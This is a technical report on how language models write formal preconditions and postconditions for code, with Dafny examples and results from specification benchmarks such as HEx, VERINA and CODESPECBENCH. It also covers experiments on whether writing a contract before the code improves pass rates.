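# Self-written preconditions and postconditions in AI code generation

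## What pre- and postconditions are, and what a verifier proves

A precondition is a condition that a piece of code's inputs must satisfy before it runs, and a postcondition is one that its result must satisfy afterward. Together they form the code's specification, also called its contract, which defines what the code must achieve but not how. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification on every allowed input. Engineers have used verifiers on operating-system kernels and distributed systems, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Most software has no formal specification because writing one takes training and time.

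Large language models can write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and they can also write specifications. In the workflow of *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code writes the specification, the program and the proof, and runs the verifier. A specification is self-written when the same model also writes the code. The value of a proof against such a specification depends on what the verifier proves.

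### The Hoare triple

The standard notation is the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, P is the precondition, C the code and Q the postcondition. The triple means that if P holds when C starts, Q holds when C finishes. Hoare introduced the idea in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), where he put the braces around the program instead, along with rules for building a proof about a whole program from proofs about its parts. His version covers only runs that finish, so a program that loops forever satisfies any triple. Some modern verifiers also prove that the code terminates.

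Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned the logic into a method for designing software, in which the caller must satisfy the precondition and the code must satisfy the postcondition. He compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier owes nothing. Similarly, if an input breaks the precondition, the contract guarantees nothing about the result.

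Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, illustrate the triple with a small task, finding the largest number in a list *a* of integers. An empty list has no largest number, so the precondition is that *a* is not empty. The postcondition has two parts: the result *m* is an element of *a*, and no element of *a* exceeds *m*. In symbols:

- P: |a| > 0
- Q: m ∈ a, and x ≤ m for every x ∈ a

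In Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in, the task and one solution look like this:

```
method FindMax(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall x :: x in a ==> x <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
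    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The code starts with the first element, goes through the rest and keeps the largest value so far.

### Proof aids, and how the proof works

The `invariant` lines are proof aids, not specification or executable code. They help the verifier complete its proof but add nothing to what the code guarantees its users. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares them to scaffolding.

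Dafny needs the invariants because of the loop. It translates the annotated program into logical formulas and passes these to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for statements about numbers, arrays and similar objects. The solver cannot simply follow the loop to the end, because the number of passes is not known in advance. A loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass, makes a proof by induction possible. One invariant here is that no element before position *i* exceeds *m*. It holds at the start, when *i* is 1 and *m* is the first element. Each pass preserves it, because *m* is set to the value at position *i* if that value is larger, before *i* increases by one. When the loop stops, *i* equals the length of the list, so no element in the list exceeds *m*, which is the second `ensures` line.

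The same correct code fails to verify without the invariants. According to the guide *Getting Started with Dafny*, a verification error can mean that the code and the specification disagree, or only that the tool failed to find the proof, and it can be hard to tell which. Language models have the same difficulty. *AxDafny* (2026) therefore treats writing the program and writing the proof annotations as two separate tasks.

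A mistake in a proof aid, such as an invariant, is much less dangerous than a mistake in the specification. Dafny must prove every invariant before using it, so a false one makes the proof fail. But Dafny has nothing to check the `requires` and `ensures` lines against, so a proof can succeed even when those lines are wrong.

### Checking one run, or proving all of them

A specification is useful even without a proof. Prasetya and colleagues write both conditions as ordinary Python functions that return true or false. For the maximum, the postcondition is the expression `m in a and all(x <= m for x in a)`, which a program can evaluate after each run, reporting an error if it is false. If this check passes for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and the result 5, it shows only that the result is right for that list, whereas a proof covers every non-empty list of integers before the program runs.

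*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) ranks ways of checking a program by how many inputs they cover. Tests cover a finite set of chosen inputs. Run-time checks cover whatever inputs arrive in use, but they slow the program down and find an error only when it happens. Proofs cover all possible inputs, but they need richer specifications and more complex tools.

Four tools recur in the work on language models:

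- Dafny is a language of its own, and its compiler can translate verified programs into Python, Java, C# and other common languages.
- Verus verifies programs in Rust, a language for low-level systems code, and adds no run-time checks.
- Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing machine-checked mathematics; the tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* proves ordinary loops correct in it with the help of invariants.
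- Frama-C works on C programs with contracts in a language named ACSL, and can either prove a contract or compile it into run-time checks.

Even a finished proof depends on some trust in the tools. The developers of Verus, for instance, do not intend to verify the verifier itself or the Rust compiler.

### Four ways for a condition to be wrong

A postcondition can be too weak or too strict, and a precondition can be too narrow or too wide. The table shows an example of each fault for a function that returns the maximum of a list. In each example, the other condition is correct.

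| Fault | Meaning | A faulty condition for the maximum | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | It also allows wrong results | Only "no element exceeds the result" | 100 counts as a correct result for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] |
| Postcondition too strict | It rejects a correct result | "The result is larger than every other entry" | The correct result 5 fails for [5, 5, 2] |
| Precondition too narrow | It excludes valid inputs | "The list has at least two elements" | The list [7] loses its guarantee |
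| Precondition too wide | It admits invalid inputs | No precondition | The code must find an element in an empty list, which is impossible |

The result of 100 comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*. Dropping the other half of the postcondition is just as bad, because if the result only has to be an element of the list, code that returns the smallest element passes. Models do leave out such clauses. Wang and colleagues show a generated contract for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The contract specifies the length of the result but doesn't require that the result come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a result of [9] would satisfy the contract, and the verifier accepted the file.

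*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives a second set of examples, for a program that searches a sorted array. The program should return the leftmost position of a number *k*, or −1 if *k* does not occur. A postcondition is too weak if it accepts any position holding *k*, and too strict if it does not allow −1. A precondition is too narrow if it requires strictly increasing values, which excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. It is too wide if it does not require the array to be sorted.

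Verifiers do not react to these faults alike, and the reason is already in Hoare's paper. His rules of consequence start from a triple {P} C {Q} that someone has proved, and allow two changes:

- if Q implies Q′, then {P} C {Q′} holds as well;
- if P′ implies P, then {P′} C {Q} holds as well.

Loosening a postcondition or narrowing a precondition therefore never invalidates a proof, so the verifier gives no warning when either change goes too far. Code that provably meets the full specification of the maximum also meets every looser version of it, including one that requires nothing. A postcondition that is too strict, or a precondition that is too wide, requires more of the code than the request does, so correct code can fail to verify. The author then gets an error message, but it may not show whether the code, the specification or the proof aids need fixing.

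A larger program can still expose the silent faults. When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's contract, not its body. Dafny's guide describes an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. The method is correct, but Dafny cannot prove in a caller that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because a method that always returned 0 would meet the same contract. Similarly, a caller that passes the list [7] to a maximum function would fail to verify if the function's precondition were too narrow to allow that list. Most benchmarks set a single function as the task, so there are no callers to expose these faults.

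Research papers usually describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but they use the words in conflicting senses. For Huang and colleagues and for Lahiri, a specification is sound if correct code satisfies it and complete if it rules out wrong behaviour, so a postcondition that is too weak is sound but incomplete. For Wang and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, the same postcondition is complete but unsound. A precondition that excludes valid inputs is incomplete for Agarwal and colleagues but unsound for Wang and colleagues, because the latter count every output as acceptable on an excluded input. From here on, this report uses the plain words in the table instead of both terms.

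Whether a condition is wrong also depends on what it is compared with. Huang and colleagues compare specifications with existing code, and their maximum function returns −1 for an empty array. A precondition that the array is not empty is therefore too narrow for that code, though it would be correct for a request to find the largest element of a non-empty list.

### The link that no proof covers

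With a self-written specification, the process runs as follows:

request → specification → code → verifier

A person makes a request, usually in ordinary language. The model writes a specification, then code and proof aids, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification. If the verifier accepts the code, it has found a proof, but it has not checked whether the specification matches the request.

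Agarwal and colleagues put this formally. Let R be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct result for input x according to the request, and let S be the corresponding set for the specification. What the user wants and what the verifier proves about the code C are then two different statements:

- wanted: for every input x that is valid under the request, (x, C(x)) is in R;
- proved: for every input x that is valid under the specification, (x, C(x)) is in S.

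If S and R are the same set, the two statements are equivalent. The specification is then faithful, meaning that it admits every valid input and every correct result, and rejects all others. For the proof to carry over to the request, the specification only has to admit every valid input and allow no wrong result on those inputs. A verifier does not report when a specification fails the first condition (it is too narrow) or the second (it is too weak).

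No tool can compare S with R directly, because R exists only in the user's head and, incompletely, in the wording of the request. Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, and argues that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct. He gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user could want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that repeats. Either reading can be written as a precise postcondition, and a verifier would accept code that satisfies it.

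Before language models existed, Hoare argued that proofs are useful only if there is a rigorous description of what the user intends. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2024) divides verification into modelling the code in logic, specifying what it should do, and proving that the two agree. Existing tools largely automate the modelling and the proving, but a human expert has traditionally written the specification. If a person writes the specification and a model writes the code, the proof compares two separate accounts of the task, whereas with a self-written specification both accounts come from the same model.

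Such a proof can still catch slips. The postcondition for the maximum does not mention a loop, so code that stops one element too early violates it, and the proof fails. But the proof can miss a misreading of the task when the same model writes both the specification and the code. A model that took "largest" to mean "largest in absolute value" could write a postcondition and a loop that agree, and the verifier would accept them.

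## How often models write the right specification

Researchers test models on tasks where they know the right answer, because they can't compare a specification directly with what a user has in mind. Each benchmark task includes a request, a correct program and often a reference specification. Researchers usually show the model only the request and the function's signature, then compare its specification with the reference by running tests, counting the mutants the specification rejects, or using logical proof.

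### Testing a specification on right and wrong results

A program can evaluate a postcondition on any input and candidate result. For example, if the task is to find the maximum of [5, 3, 7] and the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 9, only 7 is correct.

| Postcondition | Candidates it accepts | Wrong values it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in the list | 3, 5, 7 | 7 of 9 |
| No element exceeds the result | 7, 8, 9 | 7 of 9 |
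| Both | 7 | 9 of 9 |

Each half accepts two wrong values, but no wrong value passes both. The scores depend on which wrong values a benchmark tries, and one that tried only 0, 1 and 2 would give all three postconditions a perfect score.

Prasetya and colleagues score model-written specifications in HEx, their benchmark of 40 Python tasks. A model's postcondition passes if it agrees with the reference postcondition on every test, including tests with wrong results. They score preconditions the same way, using valid and invalid inputs. They wrote 603 postcondition tests by hand, enough to exercise every branch of the reference programs, and then generated 1,662 more automatically. The extra tests exposed 32 wrong postconditions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.6% of those that had passed the handwritten tests.

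The tests can also be wrong. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) labels any result that differs from the reference result as wrong, but some tasks have several right answers. One postcondition failed because it accepted a valid answer that the benchmark had labelled as wrong. The team therefore removed 147 of the 2,494 function-level tasks, which changed no model's pass rate by more than 1.7 percentage points.

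### Counting the mutants it rejects

Instead of choosing wrong results directly, a benchmark can run wrong programs and collect what they return. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, first check that a postcondition Q holds for the reference program on every test input. They then compute the share of mutants that Q catches:

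score = (number of mutants *c* for which Q(*x*, *c*(*x*)) is false on some test input *x*) / (number of mutants)

The second step is necessary because a postcondition that is always true passes the first. It catches no mutants, so its score is zero.

Traditionally, a mutant is correct code with one small edit, such as < in place of ≤. Endres and colleagues doubted that such edits resemble real bugs, so they had GPT-3.5 write programs for each request and kept the ones that failed a test. When too few failed, they added programs that GPT-3.5 had written with a deliberate error. Postconditions caught fewer of the accidental bugs than of the deliberate ones, so a benchmark that uses only deliberate errors probably makes specifications look better than they are.

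*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) is stricter, requiring a set of postconditions to reject every mutant. A mutant that merely crashes does not count as rejected.

### Proving entailment against a reference

Tests and mutants only sample a program's possible behaviour, whereas a logical proof can compare two specifications on every input. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P̂ and Q̂ the model's. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean, use four implications. Each rules out one of the four faults:

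| Fault ruled out | What must hold for every input *x* and result *y* |
|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | P(*x*) ⇒ P̂(*x*) |
| Precondition too wide | P̂(*x*) ⇒ P(*x*) |
| Postcondition too weak | P(*x*) ∧ Q̂(*x*, *y*) ⇒ Q(*x*, *y*) |
| Postcondition too strict | P(*x*) ∧ Q(*x*, *y*) ⇒ Q̂(*x*, *y*) |

If all four conditions hold, the two specifications accept the same inputs and, on those inputs, the same results. A proof that code meets the model's specification also holds for the reference if just two of the conditions are met, the ones that rule out a too-narrow precondition and a too-weak postcondition.

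The model's postcondition must imply the reference postcondition, but the reference precondition must imply the model's. The directions differ because a stronger postcondition demands more of the code, while a stronger precondition demands less by leaving fewer inputs to handle. This agrees with Hoare's rules of consequence, under which {P} C {Q} follows from {P̂} C {Q̂} if P implies P̂ and Q̂ implies Q.

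One VERINA task is to remove the element at position *k* from an array of *n* elements, counting from 0. The reference precondition is *k* < *n*. A precondition of *k* < *n* − 1 is too narrow because it excludes the last element, and *k* < *n* + 1 is too wide because it allows position *n*, which does not exist.

Ye and colleagues used two language models as provers. Each proved fewer than 4% of the specifications correct, while more than 40% passed the tests. The team checked 20 of the disagreements by hand, and the tests were right in all of them. VERINA's scores therefore come mostly from testing the four implications. The provers date from 2025, and stronger ones should settle more cases.

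### Postconditions written from a request

Endres and colleagues gave three models 164 small Python tasks and asked for ten postconditions per task. Their main measure, accept@1, is the chance that a single generated postcondition accepts the reference program's results on all test inputs.

GPT-4 scored 0.63 when the prompt asked for the whole behaviour, and 0.77 when it asked for only one aspect of it. The simpler postconditions were correct more often but caught far fewer bugs:

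| GPT-4, from the request alone | accept@1 | Average share of mutants caught | Postconditions that caught every mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the whole behaviour | 0.63 | 85% | 35.1% |
| Asked for one aspect | 0.77 | 52% | 9.2% |

In one task, the function replaces single spaces with underscores and longer runs of spaces with a dash. GPT-4 wrote an incorrect postcondition when it tried to specify the whole behaviour. Its simpler postcondition was correct but required only that the result contain no spaces, so a function that returned an empty string would satisfy it.

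The researchers also sorted 900 of GPT-4's simpler postconditions by what they check. Nearly half included a check of the result's type, such as whether it is an integer, and these caught only 27% of mutants on average. Postconditions that checked whether the result, or part of it, equaled another expression caught 89%, but made up only 17.5% of the sample.

A high acceptance rate can mean that the postconditions check little. In *Beyond Code Generation* (2024), Prasetya and colleagues had two small models write partial postconditions, such as checks that a result is not null or lies in a certain range. They report that 99% of these postconditions were valid, but that the postconditions could not detect all bugs.

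HEx also uses accept@1, but its specifications must reject wrong results as well as accept right ones. Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models, with ten attempts per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 0.78 over preconditions and postconditions. This is close to GPT-4's 0.77, but HEx is a much harder test. The best open models reached 0.47. Many of the open models' failures had little to do with logic. For example, some models answered with long explanations instead of usable code.

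No model solved every HEx task, even with ten attempts. Most of the hardest postconditions were those whose reference version needs an explicit loop or recursion. One task that no model solved involves finding the string with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced postconditions that passed 93% of the tests but also counted repeated digits, so these postconditions accepted "11" as a stutter.

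Ambiguous requests partly caused some failures. In one task, the program must replace "spaces" with a dash, and several of Claude's postconditions failed only because they treated a vertical tab as a space. Prasetya and colleagues concede that the wording was ambiguous. The score measures agreement with the benchmark makers' reading of the request, and other readings are sometimes reasonable too.

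### Adding preconditions and a verifier

A postcondition can pass every test and still fail in a verifier, because the tests use only valid inputs. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the largest prime factor of *n*. The request limits *n* to non-prime numbers greater than 1. A generated postcondition required the result to be a prime that divides *n*, and it passed the tests. The verification tool CrossHair then reported a bug in the correct program for *n* = 1, an input the request excludes.

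Richter and Wehrheim asked three models for complete contracts, using the same 164 tasks as Endres and colleagues. They checked each contract first with tests and then with CrossHair, which spent up to 60 seconds looking for an input on which the correct program broke the contract. CrossHair also looked for invalid inputs that the precondition allowed. A contract passed the CrossHair check if the search found neither kind of input, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

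| Model | Passes the tests, one attempt | Passes CrossHair's search, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 73.6% | 66.7% |

When the prompt asked only for a postcondition, as in Endres and colleagues' study, GPT-5's pass rate was 86.6% on the tests but 13.0% with CrossHair. The other two models did about as badly, mostly because their specifications didn't exclude invalid inputs.

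CrossHair's search does not detect a precondition that is too narrow. A contract whose precondition no input satisfies would pass, since nothing could violate it. Checking contracts against mutants is therefore also necessary, because such a contract would not catch any. With ten attempts per task, each model wrote at least one contract that passed CrossHair's search for 90% or more of the tasks. But depending on the model, only 80 to 92 of the 164 tasks had a contract that also rejected every mutant on inputs known to trigger the mutants' bugs. When CrossHair had to find those inputs itself, the number fell to between 58 and 69.

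### Specifications in Lean

VERINA requires specifications in Lean, which adds the difficulty of a less common language. The best of ten general-purpose models was OpenAI's o3, with both conditions right in 52.3% of its attempts. The table shows how its conditions fared against each of the four faults, in percent of all attempts:

| Fault | Tests found it | No fault found | Undecided | Did not compile |
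|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | 1.6 | 88.7 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Precondition too wide | 9.6 | 82.0 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Postcondition too weak | 1.8 | 60.2 | 14.9 | 23.1 |
| Postcondition too strict | 2.3 | 57.1 | 17.5 | 23.1 |

Most of the failed postconditions either did not compile or were too complicated to check by testing. Tests showed that only about 2% were too weak and a similar share were too strict. The 52.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often o3 misunderstood a request, since much of the shortfall came from trouble with Lean or the limits of automatic checking. A specification that doesn't compile is also less dangerous than a wrong one that does, because the user finds out immediately.

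Wrong postconditions that compile can look convincing. One VERINA task adds two numbers whose digits are stored in reverse order, so that [2, 1] stands for 12. The model o4-mini wrote a postcondition requiring a non-empty result, digits below 10 and the correct sum. The postcondition left out the rule against leading zeros, so it also accepted [2, 1, 0], which stands for 012.

### Single functions and whole repositories

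Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on writing specifications in Python, which avoids the trouble with Lean. Their function-level tasks are 2,347 problems from the programming site LeetCode, with an average of more than 200 checks per problem. LeetCode's judge sorted inputs into valid and invalid and supplied the correct results, and faulty programs from three models supplied the wrong results. A specification passes only if it accepts every valid input and correct result and rejects every invalid input and wrong result.

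The repository-level tasks are 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For these tasks, the model also sees the relevant code as it was before the fix. Its specification must accept the fixed project's behaviour and reject the unfixed project's.

| Model | Functions: accepts all valid cases | Functions: rejects all invalid cases | Functions: both | Repositories: both |
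|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 81.9% | 61.6% | 48.6% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 54.6% | 47.8% | 18.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 47.5% | 41.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 54.0% | 41.6% | 8.6% |

On single functions, the specifications were more often too loose than too tight, though most were close to right. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's specifications rejected 92.8% of the invalid cases on average, but they rejected all of them in only 47.5% of tasks. The second figure matters more for use with a verifier, because a wrong program can pass verification if its specification has even one gap.

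The specifications that passed were rarely trivial. Chen and colleagues read 50 of GPT-5-mini's passing function-level specifications and judged all of them meaningful. They also read 50 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's passing repository-level specifications and judged 44 meaningful and 6 partial.

The low repository scores overstate how badly models understand the requests, because a model also had to write the code that attaches its checks to the running project, and that code often failed. Missing or undefined names accounted for a third of Claude's classified failures, and in another 12.4% the checks never ran. In a separate experiment on 198 issues, the researchers supplied the surrounding code and asked only for the conditions. GPT-5-mini's pass rate rose from 24.2% to 59.6%, and Claude's from 50.5% to 62.6%. These issues were relatively easy, since each already had at least one passing specification,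 but both models still wrote wrong conditions for more than a third of them.

Some of those errors were basic. One issue asked the developers of Django, a framework for building websites, to make a type of ordered set reversible. The model Qwen3-32B wrote a precondition that was true only if reversing the set failed, so its specification rejected the repaired code.

All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably score higher.

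### Whether preconditions are easier

Models usually score higher on preconditions than on postconditions, partly because preconditions tend to be simpler. In HEx, only 19 of the 40 tasks have a precondition, and 10 of those are simple expressions such as "the list is not empty". Of the 40 postconditions, only 5 are that simple and 17 need a loop or recursion.

Models often write preconditions that admit invalid inputs. In VERINA, the most common fault that tests found in o3's specifications was a precondition that was too wide. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for a precondition "as permissive as possible". Still, o4-mini once wrote `True`, which admits every input, although the request said that neither of two lists contained repeats and that one was a subset of the other. Richter and Wehrheim gave no such instruction, but between 10.4% and 12.4% of the contracts they collected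 also admitted invalid inputs. When Chen and colleagues classified the function-level failures of two models, about half were errors about the types and ranges of values.

An example from GPT-5-mini shows how a precondition can fail next to a good postcondition. The task gives two arrays of equal length and allows swaps between elements at the same position. The program must find the fewest swaps that make both arrays strictly increasing, and the request guarantees that this is possible. GPT-5-mini's postcondition recomputed the minimum and rejected all 23 wrong results in the benchmark. Its precondition checked types, lengths and ranges, but not the guarantee, so it admitted this pair:

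- [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]
- [6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]

No series of swaps can make both arrays in this pair strictly increasing. A swap does not change the sum of the two elements at a position, and here every sum is 7. If both arrays were strictly increasing, the sums would increase too.

This condition is harder to write than a check on types or lengths, because it requires working out which pairs of arrays have a solution. Preconditions seem easier than postconditions mainly when they are short and the request states them outright.

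### Right code next to a wrong specification

Models write correct code more often than correct specifications. In VERINA, o3 wrote correct code in 72.6% of attempts and correct specifications in 52.3%. On Chen and colleagues' function-level tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's code passed 91.3% of the time, while its specifications passed 41.8% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Code only has to return the right result for valid inputs, while a specification must also reject invalid inputs and wrong results. When Chen and colleagues gave partial credit for the checks passed, Claude scored 95.4% for code and 91.3% for specifications.

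Even so, the same model can get the code right and the specification wrong on a single task. One task asks for an internet address with every period replaced by "[.]". GPT-5's program did exactly this. Its postcondition required the same replacement, but also contained this line:

```
assert '.' not in result
```

The replacement text itself contains a period, so no result can satisfy both requirements and the postcondition rejects every correct answer.

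In another task, a program must determine whether a moving point can reach a cell on a grid in exactly *t* steps, moving at every step. If the point starts on the target cell, one step is not enough, because it has to leave and come back. GPT-5's code handled this case, but its postcondition omitted it and so required the wrong answer for it.

Showing a model correct code does not seem to help it write the specification. Endres and colleagues found no significant difference in accept@1 when they added the reference program to the prompt. In VERINA, o4-mini scored 51.0% without the reference code and 50.6% with it.

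## Whether writing the specification first improves the code

Models write correct code more often than correct specifications, so it is not obvious that they should write the specification first. With a specification, a verifier can prove that the code meets it. Writing the specification first might also improve the code, because the model has to work out what the program should do before deciding how to do it. Researchers test for this improvement by comparing pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with a single program, with and without a specification in the prompt.

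### Arguments for a gain

It can be easier to state what a result must be than to compute it. The integer square root of a number *n* ≥ 0 is the whole number *r* ≥ 0 for which

r² ≤ n < (r + 1)²

This is a complete postcondition, but it contains no method for finding *r*. The code needs one, such as repeatedly halving a range of candidates, and off-by-one errors are easy to make. A model that has already written the inequality can check its loop against that inequality. Writing the postcondition first helps less when the task is to transform something, such as replacing every period with "[.]", because an executable postcondition is then about as hard to write as the code.

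Writing a specification can also bring out requirements that a request leaves implicit. A request for the median of a list may not mention empty lists or lists of even length. It is easy to miss either case when writing code, but a precondition has to allow or exclude the empty list, and a postcondition has to define the median of an even-length list. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model’s Code Generation* (2025) argues that models ignore or misread parts of a request before they start coding, and that most methods for improving generated code address only later stages.

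The simplest argument for writing the specification first is that it gives the model more computation to use on the task. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, or piece of text, that it writes, and each new token can draw on the earlier ones. A 500-token specification therefore adds 500 steps of work before the first line of code. But a plan or a worked example of the same length would add just as many. To show that the specification itself matters, an experiment needs a control in which the model writes a similar amount of other reasoning.

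### Arguments against

A model that writes a specification from a request learns nothing new about what the user wants. Let W be what the user wants, T the text of the request and F the formal specification. The model sees only T, so F can depend on W only through T. It follows that

I(W; T, F) = I(W; T)

where I(A; B) measures how much information B carries about A. The request and the specification together carry no more information about the user's wishes than the request alone. If the user wants the lower of the two middle values as the median and the request does not mention it, the model can only guess, whether it writes a specification or goes straight to code.

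Under the equation, a self-written specification can still improve the code, because models don't make full use of the information in a request. The specification can correct lapses of attention and reasoning, but cannot supply missing facts. The equation stops applying if the model can get new information while writing the specification, for instance by questioning the user or running an existing program.

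A wrong specification can also mislead the model when it writes the code. Suppose the specification is right for a share *c* of tasks. Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the pass rates on those tasks without and with the specification, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ the same rates on the remaining tasks. The overall change in pass rate is then

c(a₁ − a₀) + (1 − c)(b₁ − b₀)

The first term is the benefit from correct specifications, and the second is usually the harm from incorrect ones. If about half of the specifications are correct, there is no net benefit once an incorrect one hurts as much as a correct one helps. The harm should be smaller if the model can still see the original request while coding, as it can in the experiments below.

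A specification may also be worse if it is written before the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote contracts for C programs from the request and signature, from the code, or from combinations of these. Contracts written from the request and signature alone had the weakest results. For one group of programs with complex control flow, the verifier proved the correct program against only 5 of 663 such contracts. This is partly because the proofs need details about loops and memory that no one can know before the code exists, so a contract can fail even if it describes the request correctly.

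*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) also reports that programs with postconditions passed tests 6.5 to 14.0 percentage points less often than programs without them, though the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

### Contracts for competition problems

Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, tested whether writing the specification first improves the code, using 1,007 problems from TACO, a collection of competitive-programming tasks with tests. Their system, CG², has a model write a contract containing the program's interface, preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Each clause has a machine-readable expression and a description in ordinary language. The system uses no verifier. The contract goes into the prompt next to the original task, which takes priority if the two conflict.

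They ran five open models under four conditions:

- **No contract:** the model writes code directly from the task.
- **Own contract:** the same model first writes a contract, then the code.
- **Fine-tuned:** a copy of the model with extra training on contracts writes the contract, and the original model writes the code.
- **Fine-tuned and repaired:** the trained copy also checks its contract against the task and makes up to five attempts to repair any defects.

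The table shows how many of the 1,007 tasks each model solved.

| Model | No contract | Own contract | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |

A model's own contract raised pass@1 by 0.10 to 0.99 percentage points. With fine-tuning and repair, the total gain was 1.49 to 3.27 points. Across the five models, the models' own contracts added 25 solved tasks, fine-tuning added another 52, and repair added another 39. Improving the contracts through fine-tuning and repair therefore produced nearly four fifths of the gain.

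Fine-tuning also brought in outside knowledge, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training contracts and two of the researchers reviewed them by hand. *SpecCoder* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model that analyses the requirements before writing code.

The gains from self-written contracts are small enough to be partly luck. Each model made one attempt per task, always choosing the most likely next token, so the results don't show how much the scores vary. Changing a contract often turned a failure into a pass or a pass into a failure. For DeepSeek-Coder, the repair step fixed 32 tasks and broke 20 others. Qwen3.5's gain of one task is therefore not meaningful evidence, and DeepSeek-Coder's gain of ten could be chance. All five models improved, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they worked on the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

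The models could write up to 1,536 tokens of contract before coding, and Gidey and colleagues also did not test a plan or free-form reasoning of similar length. They did give Qwen3.5 only one part of its repaired contracts at a time. It solved 208 tasks with only the preconditions, 211 with only the postconditions and 204 with only the invariants, compared with 198 without a contract and 213 with the full contract. Preconditions do not define the result, yet adding them alone raised the total by 10 tasks, compared with 15 for the full contract. This could be noise, but it could also mean that much of the gain comes from any extra text about the task.

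In one example, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a faulty contract for a task that required combining a quantity over all contiguous subsegments of the input. The contract's description was right, but its machine-readable expression computed the quantity only once.

For example, suppose the task is to add up the largest elements of all contiguous subsegments of a list. The list [1, 2, 3] has six subsegments: [1], [2], [3], [1, 2], [2, 3] and [1, 2, 3]. Their largest elements add up to 14, whereas computing the largest element of the whole list once gives 3.

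The code written from the faulty contract failed. The fine-tuned copy then wrote a contract that was correct in both forms, and the original model solved the task with it. However, DeepSeek-Coder had also failed without any contract, so the faulty contract did not turn a success into a failure.

The researchers also judged the final contracts by hand. Even after fine-tuning and repair, only 17.5% to 42.3% were correct, depending on the model. Programs written with a correct contract passed 25% to 36% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for those written with a defective one. These are the rates *a*₁ and *b*₁ in the formula above. Measuring how much the contracts contributed would also require *a*₀ and *b*₀, the pass rates on the same two groups of tasks with no contract. Both the contract and the code are probably more likely to be right when the task is easy, as Gidey and colleagues acknowledge.

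### Plans instead of specifications

An informal plan also gives a model more text to work from before it writes code. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) had Qwen3-32B analyse each of the 164 Python tasks in HumanEval+ and suggest an algorithm and edge cases. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, then wrote the code.

| Setup | Pass@1 on HumanEval+ |
|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 78.0% |
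| Larger model alone | 84.1% |
| Larger model plans, smaller model codes | 75.6% |
| Smaller model codes, larger model reviews, smaller model fixes | 87.8% |

Planning first lowered the score by 2.4 points, or about four tasks, and did worse than either model alone. Miller also counts 15 tasks that failed only with the plans and 14 that passed only with them. That net loss of one task matches the drop from 81.1% to 80.5% on the original, less thorough HumanEval tests.

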